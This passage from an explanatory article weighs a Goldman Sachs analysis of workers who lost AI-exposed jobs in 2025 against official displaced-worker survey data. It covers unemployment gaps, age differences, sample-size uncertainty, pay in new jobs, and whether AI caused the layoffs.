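One change in the results is consistent with AI displacement. Among workers with three or more years in the lost job, 44.4% said the employer had abolished their position or shift, up from 37.5% in the previous survey. Their number rose from about 970,000 to 1.48 million, which accounts for about two thirds of the total increase in long-serving displaced workers. However, employers also abolish positions in ordinary reorganisations.

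The tables also provide a rough check on Mei's result, because they show what had happened by January 2026 to people from each kind of work, regardless of how long they had held their jobs.

| Lost job | Working again | Unemployed | Neither working nor looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 65.8% | 27.8% | 6.4% |
| Management, professional and related | 71.3% | 17.9% | 10.8% |
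| Sales | 72.1% | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| Service | 66.7% | 19.4% | 13.9% |
| Production, transport and moving goods | 60.0% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| All displaced workers | 67.6% | 19.3% | 13.1% |

Office support includes many of the clerks whose work AI can do. Displaced office support workers were about 9 percentage points more likely to be unemployed than all other displaced workers combined, which is close to Mei's 10. But they were only 2 points less likely to be working again. Most of the unemployment gap arose because more people from other occupations retired or stopped looking for work, so they weren't counted as unemployed.

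The same could be true of Mei's figure. Someone who stops looking no longer counts as unemployed, so a group that gives up less easily will have higher unemployment even if its members find jobs just as often. Comparing how many people were working after a year would settle this, but Lichtenberg doesn't report that comparison.

Managers and professionals, many of whom also do AI-exposed work, did better than average. Of managers, professionals and office support workers combined, 19.7% were unemployed, compared with 18.9% of everyone else. This gap between white-collar workers and the rest is smaller than Mei's, which must depend on a narrower definition of exposure, on the people displaced in 2025 alone, or on adjustments for differences such as education. Graduates usually find work more easily, so a small raw gap could hide a larger one between people with similar schooling.

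The Bureau's own comparison covers only long-serving workers. The Bureau found that their re-employment rates were "little different" across broad occupational groups, although unemployment among those displaced from professional jobs had risen since the previous survey, to 20.4%.

### Workers over and under 35

Mei found that people aged 35 and over who lost AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work. For people under 35, the delay was about three weeks. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work, and fewer of them held a second job alongside the new one. Mei called the results for younger workers "an encouraging sign," given the fear that AI would hurt recent graduates most.

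This resembles the April finding that younger workers lost about half as much. But it isn't clear whether Mei compared each age group with other displaced workers of the same age. If Mei compared each group with displaced workers of all ages, the two-week difference could simply mean that older people take longer to find work after any layoff.

Older people in the official data were indeed less likely to be working again, but mainly those over 55.

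| Age | All displaced workers, working again | Those with three or more years in the lost job |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 73.2% | Too few to publish |
| 25–54 | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| 55–64 | 61.0% | 57.3% |
| 65 and over | 39.8% | 38.6% |

Nearly half of those aged 65 and over were neither working nor looking for work, and many had presumably retired. A split at 35 puts a 38-year-old accountant in the same group as a 63-year-old payroll clerk, so the five weeks could be an average of short delays for the group's younger members and very long delays for its older ones.

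The results on temporary and second jobs come without numbers. People may have taken fewer temporary jobs just because they spent less time out of work and had less need of stopgaps. Second jobs are more interesting because they may be a sign of low pay. If Joyce's new full-time job paid as much as her old one, she would have less reason to work on Saturdays too.

Mei also found that college students are increasingly choosing subjects that lead to faster-growing jobs with less exposure to AI. That could protect some future workers, but it doesn't help graduates who have just lost the jobs their degrees led to. Goldman thought it was "still too early" to examine other differences, such as education and location.

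### How many people are behind the figures?

Goldman's sample has more than 15,000 displaced workers, but they lost their jobs over ten years, a period covered by five rounds of the survey. That is about 3,000 people per round. Perhaps 1,000 of those in the latest round lost a job in 2025. If a quarter of that group had AI-exposed jobs, Mei's main results describe only about 250 people.

The usual formula for the uncertainty in a gap between two percentages is:

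standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares unemployed in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them. If 30% of 250 people and 20% of 750 are unemployed, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally uses a range of 1.6 standard errors either side of the estimate, which should include the true value about 90% of the time. In this example, the range for the difference is roughly 5 to 15 points.

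If Mei used everyone displaced in 2025, the 10-point gap is probably not due to chance. If the figure covers only a quarter of them, because the rest hadn't yet been out of the job for a year, the margin of error doubles and the true gap could be close to zero.

The estimate of an extra month of job searching is more reliable. If search times typically vary by about 12 weeks around the average, its margin of error is about a week and a half. The two-week difference between the age groups is much less certain. Splitting the sample again leaves perhaps 150 older and 100 younger people from exposed jobs, which raises the margin to nearly three weeks. These are rough calculations based on assumed group sizes, but they suggest that the age result is only tentative.

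### Pay in the next job

Lichtenberg gives no pay figure for people who lost AI-exposed jobs, so their pay can't be compared with the 3% pay cut in the April study. The nearest official figure covers long-serving workers from every occupation. The share who matched their old pay in a new full-time job fell from about 62% in January 2024 to 49% in January 2026.

A fall of 13 points is probably too large to be chance, but the starting figure of 62% was unusually high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 55% in January 2008. The 2026 release mentions no adjustment for inflation, and US prices rose by about 14% between 2021 and January 2024. Someone who lost a $50,000 job in 2021 and earned $50,000 in January 2024 would have counted as earning as much as before, although the money bought 12% less. Prices rose more slowly over the latest period, so fewer people could have matched their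 old pay just because of inflation.

In the latest figures, about 27% of these workers had lost a fifth or more of their pay, only slightly more than the 25% in 2008.

The fall also doesn't seem to be concentrated in office work. The release breaks down pay by the industry of the lost job, and the shares below are based on its counts of workers who reported their earnings.

| Industry of lost job | Earning at least as much as before |
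|---|---|
| Information, finance, and professional and business services | 55% |
| Manufacturing | 44% |
| Construction | 40% |
| All industries | 49% |

The three industries in the first row employ many people in AI-exposed jobs, but workers who left them were more likely than average to match their old pay. The 55% figure is based on only about 130 people in the survey, so the difference from other industries may be due to chance. Still, the drop from 62% to 49% is not early evidence of pay cuts caused by AI.

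The limited evidence on pay in exposed occupations is consistent with this. In the November 2025 version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment to AI had come mainly through employment rather than pay. If that also holds for displaced workers, Joyce may earn her old wage once another employer hires her as a payroll clerk, but fewer employers will be hiring them. Clerks who can't find another payroll job may have to take lower-paid work, and a study of pay within an occupation wouldn't count that as a pay cut.

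Lichtenberg's October story doesn't include the share of people who moved to another AI-exposed job. A high share wouldn't be surprising, since accountants who lose their jobs usually look for accounting work.

### Exposure and cause

Whether a job counts as AI-exposed depends on its tasks, not on why the employer cut it. If Joyce has an AI-exposed job and her employer goes bankrupt after losing its biggest customer, she still counts as someone who lost an AI-exposed job.

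Employers attributed only a small share of the group's job losses to AI. If the three-year total was spread evenly, about 2.5 million people were displaced in 2025, and the group, a quarter of them, numbered about 620,000. Employers blamed AI for roughly 55,000 announced cuts that year, equal to 9% of the group. If all 55,000 people were still unemployed a year later, when 20% of them would have been anyway, the group's unemployment share would be about 7 points higher, less than the 10-point gap Mei found. Many of them will in fact have found work, so layoffs that employers openly attributed to AI can't explain most of the gap.

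AI could still be responsible for the rest in two ways. It may have caused many more layoffs than employers said, or it may have made the search harder for people who lost their jobs for other reasons. After the bankruptcy, Joyce applies to ten other companies, and four of them no longer need a payroll clerk because they use AI. Her search takes longer because of AI, even though AI had nothing to do with her layoff. Mei's comparison would pick up this effect, but a count of AI layoffs would miss it.

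A weak market for office workers could produce the same delay without AI. In Goldman Sachs' *There are growing signs of weakness in the US job market* (2025), Mei and Manuel Abecasis wrote that hiring was low and that it was "harder than usual for the unemployed to find jobs". A general slowdown should affect both of Mei's groups and so have little effect on the gap between them, but a slowdown concentrated in office jobs would still affect it. For example, technology companies that hired too many people during the pandemic might stop recruiting for several years whether or not AI can write software.

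Official figures for long-serving workers who lost their jobs show that unemployment varied widely between office industries. In January 2026, 31% of those displaced from professional and technical services were unemployed, the same share as in finance. In the information industry, which includes software publishers and the media, the share was only 8%, and more people had found work than in the previous survey. The information figure comes from a few dozen people, and it rises to 19%, about the national average, when workers with shorter service are included. But if AI exposure were the main factor in who stayed unemployed, the industry should have done worse than average.

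Federal job cuts probably don't explain much of the unemployment gap, even though many government employees do office work that AI could speed up. Only 16.3% of displaced government workers were unemployed in January 2026. Another 20.9% were neither working nor looking for work.

Office workers may also have taken longer to find jobs before AI arrived, because they often have more savings and can afford to be choosy. Goldman's data go back to 2016, which makes it possible to compare the gap in 2025 with the gap in earlier years:

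new part of the delay = (exposed − other, 2025) − (exposed − other, before ChatGPT)

If people from exposed jobs took four weeks longer in 2025 but had already taken three weeks longer in 2018, only one week of the gap is new. If there was no gap in 2018, all four weeks are new. Either way, the increase would also include the effects of everything else that changed for office workers in those years. Comparing payroll clerks with other office staff whose work AI can't easily do would remove more of those effects, but it would divide the sample of about 250 people into very small groups.

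The survey's definition of displaced workers excludes the self-employed, so the data omit some of the people AI has hurt most directly. A freelance translator whose clients have all switched to AI, for example, isn't counted, however long she goes without work.

### When better evidence could arrive

The next round of the Displaced Worker Survey should take place in January 2028 and cover job losses from 2025 to 2027. It will include 2025 again, but with different respondents, and those who lost jobs that year will have had at least two years to find work. That would show whether the extra unemployment lasted, and more AI layoffs in 2026 and 2027 would make the estimates more precise. People will have forgotten some short periods without work by then, so job searches may look longer than they were.

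Slow hiring will still complicate the comparison. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman expects it to last another year. If it does, many people displaced in 2026 will be looking for work in much the same conditions as Joyce.

Later rounds of the survey can't measure a ten-year loss, because interviewers ask only about the previous three years and don't follow the same people for a decade. Measuring it would take tax records or the National Longitudinal Surveys, whose younger members were between 40 and 45 in 2025. The ten-year loss for someone who lost an AI-exposed job in 2025 can't be measured until 2035.
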